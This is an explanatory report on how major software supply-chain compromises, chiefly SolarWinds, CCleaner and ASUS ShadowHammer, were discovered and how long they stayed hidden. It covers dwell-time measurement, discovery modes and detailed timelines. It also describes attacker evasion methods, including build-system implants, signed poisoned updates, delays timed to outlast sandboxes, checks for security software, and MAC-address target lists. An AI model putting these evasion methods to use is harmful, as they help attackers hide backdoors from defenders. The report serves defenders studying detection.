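# How major supply-chain compromises were discovered and how long they stayed hidden

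## Supply-chain compromise, dwell time and ways of being found

A supply-chain compromise is an attack that reaches its victims by tampering with a product, update, component or supplier they trust. An attacker who gets into one supplier, or one component that many suppliers use, can use normal installation and updates to deliver a backdoor (hidden code or a hidden weakness that gives an attacker access) to everyone downstream, without breaking into each victim separately. In the best-known case, at the American software company SolarWinds, the stored source code was not altered, the compromised update carried the company's own signature, and about 18,000 customers installed it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

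Some attacks that spread through popular software fall outside this section. The same work also counts the 2023 attacks on MOVEit Transfer, a file-transfer product, as a supply-chain case, although the attackers exploited an unknown flaw and reached more than 2,500 organisations without altering the product. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (2026), a study of attacks on chip-design tools, distinguishes accidental weaknesses that somebody later exploits from deliberate interference with trusted tools and components. The distinction matters for measuring how long a compromise stayed hidden, because there is no date on which an attacker inserted an accidental flaw. The study divides a deliberate attack into injection of the malicious code, propagation along the chain to the target, and exploitation. Defenders can catch it during any of these phases.

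### From source code to user

Programmers write software as source code and store it in a repository, which keeps a history of every change. In an open-source project, anyone can read the code and propose changes, but only a maintainer has the authority to accept them and release the software. A build system turns the source code into the program shipped to users, usually pulling in components that other people wrote. The producer signs the result and places it on an update server, from which installed copies fetch new versions, or in a package registry, a public store such as npm or PyPI from which developers install components.

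SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of security guidelines agreed across the software industry, lists the points on this route where tampering can happen and gives a known example for each. The table simplifies that list.

| Stage | How an attacker can tamper | Known example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and review | Someone with access adds a malicious change | A contractor for SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, redirected funds to themselves |
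| Source repository | An intruder takes over the server that stores the code | An attacker inserted two malicious changes into the programming language PHP |
| Choice of what to build | The attacker builds from code other than the published source | The Great Suspender, a browser extension |
| Build | An implant alters the program during the build | SolarWinds |
| Publication | The attacker uploads a file with stolen credentials | Codecov, a tool for testing code |
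| Distribution | A server that passes on copies delivers altered ones | A researcher ran such servers for several registries and could have done so |
| Selection by the user | The attacker registers a name that resembles a popular one | An imitation of the package Browserify |

Each component has its own repository, build and publication step, so the whole table also applies to it and to the components inside it. An attacker who compromises one small library can reach programs whose makers have never heard of it. *ORCA* (2025) cites an inventory by Ladisa and colleagues that counts 107 distinct ways to attack the supply chain.

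The SLSA guidelines compare software supply-chain security to food safety, where an ingredient list is only as credible as the factory is clean and the jar's lid is tamper-proof. The lid doesn't protect against contamination that happens before the factory seals the jar.

### Why a valid signature can cover a poisoned program

A digital signature lets a user's computer check whether a program file has changed since its producer signed it. The producer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. When the file is finished, the producer's signing system computes a short fingerprint of it, called a digest, and uses the private key to derive a signature from the digest. The user's computer computes the digest of the file it received and uses the public key to check it against the signature. If even one character has changed since the signing, the check fails.

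Code signing proves that nobody has modified the code and identifies the signer, according to a white paper by Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues (2018) for the US standards institute NIST. More exactly, the signature identifies who controlled the code at the time of signing (NIST bulletin, 2018).

Suppose the attacker is already inside the build system and turns *F* into a poisoned file *F′* before signing. The producer's own equipment then computes and signs *H(F′)*. On the user's computer, the digest matches and the key is genuine, so the check succeeds. This is the correct result, because the producer did sign this file and nobody has changed it since. The malicious code also gets whatever privileges the customer granted the legitimate product.

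Newer schemes add an attestation, a signed statement of which source code and build process produced a file, but they have the same weakness. In May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a family of JavaScript components, and every file carried a valid attestation naming the correct repository and build procedure. Kurmi (2026), writing for the security company StepSecurity, described the attestations as meeting SLSA's Build Level 3. SLSA (2026) replied that the signatures were valid but the build platform lacked the isolation between builds that Level 3 requires, which would have blocked this particular route. But an attestation records what the build platform observed, so once an attacker's code runs inside the platform, a malicious file can still have an accurate attestation.

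An independent rebuild can expose tampering during the build that a signature cannot. Someone else builds the same source code on separate machines and compares the result with the original file. If the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always yields an identical file, a poisoned original will differ from a clean rebuild. This does not help when the malicious code is in the source, because both files will then contain it. SLSA (2025) therefore extended its guidelines to the writing, review and management of source code, but they still do not cover a harmless-looking change that deceives an honest reviewer, according to SLSA's own *Threats & mitigations*.

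### What defenders can see after installation

Once the poisoned program runs on a victim's machine, defenders have another chance to detect it by its behaviour. It typically contacts a command-and-control server, which the attacker uses to send instructions to compromised systems. An attacker who has reached thousands of organisations may care about only a handful, and sends further malware, called a second stage, only to those. The others keep a backdoor that does very little, so defenders there have little to notice.

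Most monitoring relies on endpoint detection and telemetry. Endpoint detection is software that watches programs on a computer and raises alerts on suspicious behaviour, such as a payroll program reading stored passwords. Telemetry consists of the records that security software sends from many machines to its maker. A connection that looks harmless on one computer can stand out when it appears on several hundred that all installed the same update the week before.

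Endpoint detection and inspecting packages before installation both have blind spots. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the annual review by Google's incident-response business, describes intruders who establish themselves on network appliances and on the systems that host virtual machines, where endpoint detection usually cannot run. *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) notes that a major public collection of malicious packages records only what each package did alone in a sandbox, a sealed test environment. The later steps of a multi-stage attack take place, and leave their traces, across computers, networks and cloud services.

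### Three clocks for one attack

Dwell time is how long a compromise exists before anyone on the defending side recognises it. For an ordinary break-in the measurement is simple enough. VERIS, a vocabulary for recording security incidents that the telecommunications company Verizon developed, counts from the initial compromise to the discovery. A supply-chain compromise has at least two plausible starting points, the attacker's arrival at the supplier and the arrival of the poisoned product at the users, and a further delay often follows before anybody outside hears of it. Hence three clocks:

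- Entry-to-discovery time runs from the attacker's first access to the supplier until discovery.
- Release-to-discovery time runs from the first poisoned release reaching users until discovery.
- Discovery-to-disclosure time runs from discovery until somebody tells the public or the victims.

An invented case shows how far apart the key dates in a supply-chain compromise can be. On 6 January 2025 an attacker uses a stolen password to enter a payroll software company's network. The company unknowingly ships the first malicious update on 15 September. On 22 September a hospital's endpoint detection software flags the payroll program, but an analyst dismisses the alert as a false alarm. A second alert arrives on 6 October, and the analyst traces it to the update and calls the company, which warns all its customers on 9 October.

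Entry-to-discovery time is 273 days, release-to-discovery time is 21 days and discovery-to-disclosure time is 3 days. A newspaper could correctly report that the attack "went unnoticed for nine months" or "for three weeks". The dismissed alert of 22 September does not count as the discovery, because nobody recognised the compromise that day. Counting it would reduce the release-to-discovery time to 7 days.

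The figures also measure different people's performance. The 273 days mainly reflect the supplier's defences, and the 21 days reflect how well everyone who could have examined the update or its behaviour did so. The last 3 days depend on how quickly the people who knew about the compromise chose to disclose it, not on the attacker's stealth, so the time from discovery to disclosure is not part of dwell time.

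The earliest date is usually the hardest to establish. In April 2025 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, published a standard format for incident reports, with separate fields for the times of occurrence, detection and the report. A final report must give the time of detection, but the time of occurrence is optional, to be given "if known". One reason it may not be known is that organisations delete old logs. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, warns that the common practice of keeping logs for 90 days prevents investigators from seeing how a long intrusion began. If the payroll company followed that practice, its records on 6 October would reach back only to 8 July. Investigators could then say only that the attacker had been inside for at least 90 days, missing the other 183. Published times from entry to discovery are often minimums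 like this.

### The whole campaign and the single victim

All three clocks describe the campaign as a whole. Each customer also has its own dwell time, which starts when the poisoned update arrives in its network. If the hospital installed the update on 18 September, its dwell time is 18 days. If a school authority installs the same update on 3 October, overlooks the warning of 9 October and finds the backdoor on 17 November, its dwell time is 45 days, and the attack was public knowledge for 39 of them.

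Published averages nearly always measure how long attackers stayed in a single victim's network. Mandiant reports a median dwell time of 14 days for the intrusions it investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage cases and for cases of North Korean IT workers who had obtained jobs under cover. Intrusions with one stealthy backdoor, BRICKSTORM, averaged 393 days. These figures cover all kinds of targeted attacks, but only those that someone eventually found. The 14 days cannot be compared with the payroll company's 273, because the first is a typical stay in one network and the second is the length of an entire operation.

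### Modes of discovery and triggers

The mode of discovery is who found the compromise and by what kind of activity. The Financial Stability Board's format sorts discoveries into external and internal ones, from the point of view of the organisation that files the report. That works badly for supply chains. The hospital's discovery was internal to the hospital, yet for the payroll company it was a report from a customer. A classification by activity avoids the problem:

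- Alert at a victim: security software or security staff at an affected organisation notice something wrong on its own machines, as at the hospital.
- Security-company telemetry: analysts at a security firm see a pattern in the records from many customers' machines, perhaps before any of those customers has noticed anything.
- Observation by a user or developer: somebody who is not on watch for attacks sees a program misbehave, or a file that differs from what it should be, and looks into it. SLSA's threat analysis suggests that a large number of engaged users may shorten the time to detection, though it offers no measurements.
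- Automated registry scanning: programs inspect packages in a public registry for signs of malice. Kurmi credits StepSecurity's own AI-based scanner with detecting the TanStack packages.
- Retrospective hunt: investigators search old records or systems for signs they have learned from a newly discovered attack. This requires that the old records still exist.
- Leak or journalism: documents, insiders or reporters reveal an operation.

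Attackers also reveal many ordinary intrusions. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, victims noticed the intrusion themselves 52% of the time, outsiders told them 34% of the time, and attackers announced themselves 14% of the time. For ransomware, that last figure rises to 44%, since the attacker needs the victim's attention to be paid, while an attacker who wants a backdoor to last has no such reason to reveal it.

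Some compromises end without being discovered. *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks* (2018) lists four possible outcomes for a weakness hidden in code: defenders catch the attacker using it, defenders find it by testing, a programmer finds it while revising the code, or a programmer unknowingly removes it while rewriting that part for unrelated reasons. A backdoor removed in this last way has no discovery date, so nobody can measure how long it stayed hidden.

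The trigger is the first observed anomaly that led to the discovery. At the hospital, the mode was an alert at a victim, and the trigger was, say, a payroll program contacting an unfamiliar server at three in the morning. If a security company had seen the same nightly connection in its telemetry, or a network administrator had noticed it, the trigger would have been the same but the mode would have been different. Existing vocabularies don't make this distinction clearly. VERIS includes the question "what tipped them off?" but records the answer under the method of discovery, and the Financial Stability Board uses "reporting trigger" to mean the condition that obliges a firm to file a report.

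Attackers also have more control over how a backdoor behaves than over the victim's monitoring. An attacker who learns that the payroll backdoor was found because it connected outside office hours can make the next one connect during them. The hospital's endpoint detection will still be running, and may pick up a different mistake.

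## SolarWinds: found through FireEye's own breach

In December 2020 the American security company FireEye traced a break-in on its own network to Orion, a program for monitoring and managing computer systems. Orion's maker, SolarWinds, had unknowingly been shipping a backdoor in its updates since March. FireEye published its findings on 13 December in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) and named the backdoor SUNBURST. The company later attributed the campaign to APT29, a hacking group that press reports link to Russia. In February 2021 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified that substantial evidence pointed to Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's hearing record, *Open Hearing* (2022). Russia has denied involvement.

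### From first access to disclosure

SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, the company's first detailed timeline, published in January 2021, dates the earliest suspicious activity on its systems to September 2019. Cybersecurity Dive gives the day as 4 September. In October the attackers added harmless code to an Orion release to test whether code inserted during the build would reach the finished product. On 20 February 2020 they began inserting the SUNBURST backdoor with a separate tool, SUNSPOT, which ran inside the automated build system. Customers downloaded the compromised releases between March and June. In June the attackers removed their code from SolarWinds' systems. FireEye told SolarWinds about the backdoor on 12 December and told the public the next day.

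The removal of SUNBURST from SolarWinds' build system in June ended the supply of new poisoned updates, and an engineer inspecting the system after that would not have found it. The copies already installed kept working. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, searched its records for computers that had looked up SUNBURST's internet domain and found lookups from April to November, with a peak in July.

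In May 2021 SolarWinds said the attackers had gained access by January 2019, earlier than it had previously reported. Its investigators had found that the attackers had stolen credentials and had lasting access to the company's development systems and email for at least nine months before the trial run. Tucker's *Hackers targeted SolarWinds earlier than previously known* (2021) quotes the chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, as saying that the attackers were doing "very early recon activities" in January 2019. SolarWinds still did not know when or how they had first got in. It ruled out a known flaw that it had failed to patch, and thought the most likely routes were a previously unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or the deception of an employee.

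| Clock | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to discovery, January 2021 timeline | 4 September 2019 | 12 December 2020 | 465 days |
| Entry to discovery, May 2021 revision | January 2019 | 12 December 2020 | at least 681 days |
| Release to discovery | 24 March 2020 | 12 December 2020 | about 263 days |
| Discovery to disclosure | 12 December 2020 | 13 December 2020 | 1 day |

Two of these dates are approximate. On 24 March, SolarWinds signed the poisoned file that FireEye later analysed, so customers could have received it that day or later. FireEye examined Orion sometime after 8 December and had confirmed the backdoor by 12 December, so the last figure could be as high as five days.

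The May 2021 revision lengthened the time from entry to discovery by at least 216 days but did not change the time from release to discovery. Public statements rarely specified which of the two they meant. At the Senate hearing alone, Marco Rubio spoke of five to six months and perhaps closer to a year, and Dianne Feinstein spoke of eight months.

### How SUNBURST stayed quiet

The attackers placed SUNBURST in a component that Orion loads in normal operation. They named the malicious code to resemble SolarWinds' own and used an unrelated inventory routine to start it. SUNSPOT had added the code before SolarWinds signed the file, so the signature was valid.

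*SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* (Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin, 2020) describes the checks the backdoor ran before it contacted anyone. It first confirmed that Orion's own program was running it. It then looked at the date of its file and did nothing until 12 to 14 days had passed, picking the exact delay at random. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, told the Senate hearing that the delay was 11 days, and that a defender who noticed the new connection would not associate it with an update from almost two weeks earlier. The backdoor also stopped if the computer did not belong to an organisation's Windows network, or if the network had one of a list of names such as "lab.local" and "swdev.local". Eckels and colleagues suspect that these were SolarWinds' internal networks, which the attackers wanted to avoid.

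SUNBURST then searched for security software, using a list of antivirus and analysis tools stored as digests to hide the product names from anyone reading the code. If it found a listed program or driver running, it paused and tried again later. If it found a listed background service, it changed a Windows setting so that the service would not start after the next restart. Mandia told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the malware looked for nearly 50 products and shut them down. His account simplifies what Eckels and colleagues found, since in many cases the backdoor only waited, and a service it had disabled could keep running until the computer restarted. George Kurtz, the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, said at the same hearing that his company's product could register such tampering, but that an intruder with an administrator's powers can do almost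 anything on a machine.

If all the checks passed, SUNBURST made contact in two stages. It first looked up a name under a domain the attackers controlled, using the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into numerical addresses. The name included the victim's network name in encoded form, so the attackers could tell from the lookup whose computer they had reached. Their server replied with a numerical address, and the range it fell in determined whether the backdoor kept waiting, became active or shut down for good. The backdoor could pause for up to nine hours between lookups.

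Only activated copies of SUNBURST went on to the second stage and connected to a command-and-control server, which could send them commands to copy files, run programs or restart the machine. SUNBURST formatted its messages to look like those of the Orion Improvement Program, a legitimate Orion function that reports to SolarWinds. The server's replies looked like ordinary technical data, with the commands spread over many strings of letters and digits. SUNBURST also kept its records in one of Orion's existing settings files, so defenders had no unfamiliar new file to find.

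The attackers activated very few copies of the backdoor. In an interview published by CBS News as *Transcript* (2020), Mandia said that more than 300,000 organisations used SolarWinds' products, about 18,000 had the backdoor, and the attackers had gone after about 50. Later counts were somewhat higher. Microsoft identified 60 victims among its customers, and the White House put the total at about 100 companies and nine federal agencies in February 2021. SolarWinds estimated in May that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST. The government's count may include organisations that the same group hacked by other routes, since the Wall Street Journal had reported that about 30% of the victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds.

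The 18,000 figure came from SolarWinds' download records. The company said that some of these customers never installed the update and others ran Orion on servers without internet access. It also said that a sample of DNS records suggested that only a very small share of those with connected servers ever communicated with the attackers' command-and-control server.

At the chosen victims, the attackers used the backdoor as little as possible. They stole credentials, logged in as employees, and removed their malware once they had a legitimate way in. FireEye found that they connected mainly from addresses in the victim's own country and named their machines after real ones on the victim's network. Charles Carmakal, an executive at Mandiant, then FireEye's incident-response business, said in the Taipei Times (2020) that the servers were in the same city as the employee the attackers were impersonating.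 The attackers also used separate addresses for each victim, so defenders who identified the servers in one attack could not find other victims by searching for the same addresses. Much of this equipment was in American data centres, and US law bars the National Security Agency from monitoring domestic networks. Smith thought the attackers chose this location to make detection less likely.

Some of the attackers' disguises left traces. The machine names they borrowed appeared in security certificates that anyone scanning the internet could read, so an organisation could have searched for its own computer names at unfamiliar addresses. Login records could also expose an impostor if the same account was used in two places too far apart for the employee to have travelled between them in time. FireEye described both methods on 13 December, by which time defenders had a reason to use them.

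A more basic weakness was that SUNBURST could do nothing until it reached its operators, and Orion does not need internet access to work. At the hearing, Senator Ron Wyden said that the US Internal Revenue Service had installed Orion on a server with no internet connection, where the backdoor was harmless. He argued that standard firewall rules, which block every connection an organisation has not specifically allowed, would have protected other agencies too. Mandia replied that it depended, because his company staged more than 600 test intrusions a year and a firewall had never stopped one. His point was about skilled intruders in general, who can try another route, as this group could. SolarWinds' own analysis supports Wyden's narrower point about this backdoor on Orion servers. The backdoor's need for a connection also created an opportunity for detection, because it made servers connect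 to unfamiliar addresses they had no need to contact.

### The second phone

The discovery began in late November 2020, when an automated alert unrelated to Orion showed that a second phone had been registered to a FireEye employee's account. Employees logged in from outside with a password and a code sent to a registered phone. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out, Kevin Mandia told two House committees in his *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (2021). FireEye followed it up anyway and found that the employee had not registered a new device, which meant someone else was using the account.

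The journalist Kim Zetter credits a Mandiant analyst with this step. In the abstract of her talk *Sun Stroke*, she describes the alert as routine and says many others would have ignored it. Accounts differ on the details. r-dube's *FireEye Breach Discovery*, a summary of press reports, says the alert went to both the employee and the security team and that someone tried to enrol the phone, whereas Mandia describes a phone already registered. The discovery came from an alert at a victim, triggered by the attackers' use of a stolen login with a second phone rather than by SUNBURST's own behaviour.

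FireEye put about 100 people on the investigation. They compared the intruders' methods with 17 years of case records and found no match. They asked Microsoft and US intelligence agencies about the internet addresses the intruders had used, and nobody had seen them before. The intruders had searched for particular people and documents, which suggested a foreign intelligence service. They had also taken the tools FireEye uses to test its customers' defences. On 8 December FireEye announced that it had been hacked and released more than 500 countermeasures against the stolen tools. Mandia said he had received legal advice that FireEye had no duty to disclose the breach at that point.

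The investigators still did not know how the intruders had got in. Every other lead had run out, and the earliest trace of the intruders was on a server running Orion. FireEye took the product apart by translating the finished program back into a form that specialists can read, and found SUNBURST inside. Mandia told the senators that the update contained 18,000 files, 3,500 of them executable, and that the work produced more than a million lines of assembly code, the low-level instructions a processor carries out. In Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020), Carmakal gave a much smaller figure of 50,000 lines of source code. The two numbers may describe different parts of the work.

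Mandia called Orion "the last place you'd look for an intrusion" and said his staff had spent thousands of hours investigating everything else first. That partly explains why other victims had missed it. Few organisations can examine a supplier's finished program this closely, and an investigator who finds an intruder using a valid login has many simpler explanations to rule out before suspecting a signed update.

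After announcing the backdoor, FireEye worked with Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy to take over the attackers' domain. They could then answer each of SUNBURST's lookups with an address that the malware treated as a command to shut down permanently. Unit 42 dates the takeover to 15 December. The takeover did not remove intruders who had already moved deeper into a network, and later searches found further malware.

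The breach at FireEye stayed hidden for about four months. Mandiant told Wired that its copy of Orion had become infected on 28 July 2020, according to *The DOJ discovered the SolarWinds breach months before it was made public*, a repost of Wired's reporting by techspiro5 (2023). The intruders were seldom active during those months. Mandia said they might spend three hours on the network one day, then return a week later for another couple of hours.

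### Three detections that came earlier

By the time FireEye's analyst looked into the second phone, three other organisations had already detected the campaign without recognising it.

The US Justice Department was probably the first to notice signs of the compromise. In late May 2020, its staff saw that a server running a trial version of Orion was sending unusual traffic to an unfamiliar system on the internet. Zetter reported this in a 2023 Wired story, which Schneier quotes in *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*. The department brought in Mandiant and Microsoft. The investigators suspected that hackers had broken into the server directly, perhaps through a flaw in Orion. They contacted SolarWinds and named a file that they thought might be involved, according to a longer Wired article by Zetter that beSpacific excerpts. SolarWinds' engineers could not find a vulnerability in their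 code, and after some weeks the exchange stopped with the question unresolved.

Both sides seem to have been looking for an accidental flaw. If the engineers checked the stored source code, they were checking a version that had never contained the backdoor. Comparing the file on the department's server with a clean rebuild could have revealed the difference. By June the attackers had also removed their code from the build system, and SolarWinds' timeline gives no reason for the timing.

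This was the most damaging of the three failures. If the investigators had recognised the backdoor at the end of May, it would have been discovered about 68 days after its release instead of 263. Mandiant's own copy of Orion was not infected until two months later, around the time the company was helping the department.

The security company Volexity came across the same attackers at an American think tank, where it dealt with three intrusions. SecurityWeek's *Group Behind SolarWinds Hack Bypassed MFA to Access Emails* reports that the group had gone undetected there for several years. After Volexity first expelled the intruders, they returned through a backdoor they had planted three years earlier and never used. "We shut down one door, and they quickly went to the other," Volexity's Steven Adair told Zetter, as quoted in Longreads' *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply Chain Hack Ever*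 (2023). In the second intrusion, they stole a secret key from the email server, which let them log in with a password and skip the phone check.

The third intrusion, in June and July 2020, came through Orion. Volexity concluded that the think tank's SolarWinds server was the likely source, but could not tell whether the attackers had exploited an unknown flaw or got in another way, so it felt unable to report the case to SolarWinds. Its hesitation was reasonable, since it was investigating a single victim and the group had already entered that network in several ways. Volexity recognised the connection only in December, when it compared its records with the signs of compromise FireEye had published.

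Palo Alto Networks also came close to discovering the compromise when it stopped an attack on its own network. On 29 September its security staff saw their Orion server look up SUNBURST's domain, and on 5 October the server downloaded a second-stage program, which the company's endpoint detection product blocked before it could run. The staff isolated the server, investigated, found that the attackers had taken nothing, and informed SolarWinds. "We thought this was an isolated incident," Unit 42 wrote afterwards. The investigation had not established how the attackers gained control of the Orion server, and 69 more days passed before FireEye announced how they had done it.

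All three organisations had traced the trouble to an Orion server, and two of them had told SolarWinds. In January 2021 SolarWinds acknowledged two earlier support cases that it now believed might be related to SUNBURST. It had investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies. SolarWinds did not name the customer, but the description fits the Justice Department's case. It dated the second case to November 2020, but Palo Alto Networks says it notified SolarWinds in October, so there may have been a further report.

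SolarWinds was in the best position to compare such reports. Victims had little reason to tell one another about an unexplained server problem and, as Mandia noted, feared lawsuits and bad publicity if they did. Smith testified that even after the discovery, Microsoft's contracts with federal agencies barred it from telling one agency that another had been attacked, so it had to ask each victim to pass on the warning.

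At the Senate hearing, Susan Collins asked Mandia whether the government would still have been unaware of the campaign without FireEye's disclosure. He believed somebody would have uncovered it "over time". He said none of the officials he briefed in December were surprised, because they had already sensed that something was wrong on certain networks but could not find the cause. The Justice Department's experience supports his account of officials' suspicions, but gives less support to his prediction that somebody would have uncovered the campaign. The department had the right server, a suspicious file and help from two expert companies, and the campaign still ran for another six months.

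## CCleaner and ASUS: found through antivirus data

Security companies found backdoors in the clean-up program CCleaner in 2017 and in the computer maker ASUS's update tool in 2019 through the products they ran on customers' machines. FireEye, by contrast, found the later SolarWinds backdoor while investigating a break-in on its own network. The CCleaner and ASUS backdoors reached very large numbers of ordinary users, but the attackers were targeting only a few of them, and the security products did not show which ones.

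### How the backdoor got into CCleaner

CCleaner deletes temporary files and does other routine maintenance on Windows computers. The Czech antivirus company Avast bought its maker, Piriform, on 18 July 2017, after attackers had already broken into Piriform's network. Avast's *Recent findings from CCleaner APT investigation reveal that attackers entered the Piriform* (2018) dates their first access to 11 March 2017. At five in the morning, they logged in to a developer's unattended workstation through TeamViewer, a program for controlling a computer remotely. They entered the correct password on the first attempt, and Avast guessed that it had leaked from another service. In April they installed a backdoor called ShadowPad on four Piriform computers, including a build server.

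The first compromised build appeared on 2 August, and Piriform unknowingly released it on 15 August as version 5.33. Avast's *Update to the CCleaner 5.33.6162 Security Incident* (2017) puts the number of affected users at 2.27 million. Some press reports had implied 2 billion, which was the total number of CCleaner downloads since its launch.

Cisco Talos (2017), the research group of the network company Cisco, reported that the malicious code ran before CCleaner's own code, unpacked a backdoor in the computer's memory and erased the traces of the unpacking. The backdoor waited 601 seconds, probably to outlast automated test systems that run a program for only a few minutes, and stopped if the user was not an administrator. Otherwise it sent a description of the computer to a command-and-control server. It labelled these messages with the address of a genuine Piriform website so that the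 traffic would look legitimate to anyone inspecting it.

### What the security products detected

The installer carried Piriform's valid signature because the attackers had altered the program before the build machine signed it, as also happened later at SolarWinds. When Cisco Talos published its analysis, only one of 64 antivirus engines on the public scanning service VirusTotal flagged the file.

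The two products that caught the CCleaner backdoor monitored programs for suspicious behaviour. Morphisec, a security company, sells software that blocks attacks in memory. Its chief technology officer, Gorelik (2017), reports in *Morphisec Discovers CCleaner Backdoor Saving Millions of Avast Users* that CCleaner was injecting code into itself and loading a library straight into memory. Programs normally load libraries from files on disk, where a scanner can check them. The attackers had also stripped identifying headers from the library to hide it from tools that search memory.

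Morphisec's product blocked CCleaner installations at customer sites on 20 and 21 August, five days after the release. Nobody examined these alerts for three weeks, so they did little good. The same was true later of alerts about the telephone software 3CX, which staff dismissed as false. On 11 September some customers sent Morphisec their logs, and Morphisec investigated and warned Avast the next day.

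Cisco Talos found the same installer on 13 September, while testing a new detection technology with customers. It says it notified Avast immediately. Avast dates the message to the morning of 14 September, when it had already been working on the problem for two days, and believes that Morphisec had also told Cisco. Cisco and Morphisec both describe their discoveries as separate. Unless a tip prompted Cisco's search, the CCleaner compromise would probably have been caught that week even without Morphisec's customers.

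Piriform had meanwhile released version 5.34, without the backdoor, on 12 September. Existing copies remained dangerous because the free edition did not update itself. Avast worked with law enforcement to take down the attackers' server on 15 September and told the public on 18 September.

### Forty computers out of 2.27 million

Avast at first wrongly reassured users that the second stage had never activated. It based this on data from the about 30% of CCleaner users who also ran its security software, whose machines showed no sign of it. Within days, Cisco Talos obtained an archive of the seized server's files and found that more than 700,000 computers had reported to the server over four days in September, and that 20 of them had received the second stage.

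The records covered only those days because the attackers had reinstalled the database. They did so after their cheap server ran out of disk space on 10 September, as Avast (2017) worked out from the server's logs. Avast (2017) withdrew its earlier reassurance and estimated that the second stage had probably reached hundreds of computers. Investigators then found another server, to which the attackers had copied the old database before rebuilding it. According to Avast's *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident* (2017), 1,646,536 computers had contacted the attackers and 40 had received the second stage. That is about one in 57,000 of the computers with the poisoned version. The combined records start on 18 August and lack about 40 hours in September, so there may be a few more victims.

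A script on the server selected computers by comparing each one's network address, name and company network domain with lists the attackers had drawn up. Dark Reading's *CCleaner Malware Targeted Tech Giants Cisco, Google, Microsoft* names three of the listed companies, including Cisco, whose researchers were analysing the attack. The attackers also looked at internet providers, hosting companies and domain registrars, some of which could have given them a route into other supply chains.

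The attackers edited the list as they went. The two organisations with the most second-stage victims were no longer on it when the server was seized, and Avast thinks the attackers removed them once the malware had arrived. An investigator with only the final list would have missed both organisations.

Avast's first mistake shows that data from hundreds of thousands of home computers can be a poor guide to a few corporate ones. If the 40 computers had been typical of those running CCleaner, about 12 of them would have run Avast's software. But they belonged to a small number of technology and telecommunications companies, and large companies tend to install the same security product on all their machines. These companies may not have been Avast customers. Alternatively, some of the 40 computers may have run Avast's software, but it did not recognise the second stage.

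### ASUS and the list of hardware addresses

ASUS Live Update comes installed on most ASUS computers and updates the software that runs their hardware. The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky (2019) found that attackers had used Live Update to distribute a backdoor from at least June to November 2018. Kaspersky named the operation ShadowHammer.

The attackers took a genuine ASUS program from 2015, overwrote part of it without changing the file's size, and signed the result with an ASUS certificate. ASUS's own update servers then delivered it. Kaspersky (2019) found two misused certificates. ASUS had also used them to sign at least 3,000 legitimate files, so revoking the certificates would have affected a lot of harmless software. The genuine updater had a stricter type of certificate, which requires special signing hardware. Kaspersky concluded that the attackers had no access to that hardware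 and had either copied the two misused certificates or used a machine inside ASUS that held them.

Kaspersky's products did not detect the poisoned updates while ASUS was distributing them. The company found the first one on 29 January 2019, about two months after the last known delivery. Rappler reported that it had just added to its scanner a technology for detecting supply-chain attacks, which looked for unusual fragments of code hidden inside legitimate programs.

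The malware checked each computer's MAC addresses, which are hardware numbers normally unique to each network adapter. It computed a digest of each address and compared the digests with a table stored in its own code. If it found a match, it requested the second stage from the attackers' server, at a domain chosen to look like an ASUS service. If it found none, it only wrote a small settings file containing dates a week ahead.

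Kaspersky collected 230 different samples containing 14 different tables, which ranged from 8 to 307 entries and together held just over 600 addresses. Some entries came in pairs because certain addresses are not unique. For example, every user of one version of the program VMware has the same virtual adapter address. In such cases, the attackers required a second match to avoid infecting the wrong person.

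This made ShadowHammer much quieter than the CCleaner backdoor, which had contacted its server from more than 1.6 million computers. An ASUS computer that was not on the list made no suspicious connection and received no further malware, so its owner and network administrator had nothing to notice, and someone had to examine the program file itself to find the backdoor.

The method helped investigators because every copy carried a list of targets, whereas with CCleaner they needed the attackers' server to learn the targets. The MAC addresses were stored as digests, which cannot be reversed directly, but the number of possible addresses is limited, and Kaspersky recovered all of those on the list. A MAC address identifies a network adapter, not its owner, so Kaspersky could not say who the intended victims were. It also could not say how the attackers had collected the addresses.

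In June 2018 a Reddit user posted a picture of an ASUS "critical update" that had no name or version number. Others in the discussion uploaded a file to VirusTotal, but they seem to have uploaded the genuine updater instead of the update it had fetched, so the scan was uninformative. Another user described a similar message in September, and an ASUS representative suggested a virus scan. Kaspersky found these posts only after discovering the attack itself. It could not confirm that either user had received a poisoned file, though the September update had a release date of March 2015, the same month as the old program the attackers were reusing.

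### From 57,000 users to a million

Kaspersky found the poisoned updater on the computers of more than 57,000 of its customers. The company said it could not calculate a worldwide total from its own data, but estimated that the attack might have affected more than a million users. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019), from the European Union institutions' computer emergency team, gives a total of around 500,000.

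To estimate the total number of affected computers from one company's customers, researchers divide the number of cases found by the share of all affected computers that run the company's product. A total of one million implies that 5.7% of affected ASUS computers ran Kaspersky, and a total of 500,000 implies 11.4%. A modest disagreement about market share can therefore double or halve the estimate.

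The share also varies by country. About half of the affected Kaspersky customers were in Russia, Germany and France, and less than 5% were in the United States, according to an Associated Press report carried by MarketBeat (2019). That probably reflects where Kaspersky had customers as much as where the malicious updates went. Symantec, an American antivirus company, counted about 13,000 more recipients among its own users. The firm evidence therefore covers about 70,000 computers, and "more than a million" is a rough estimate.

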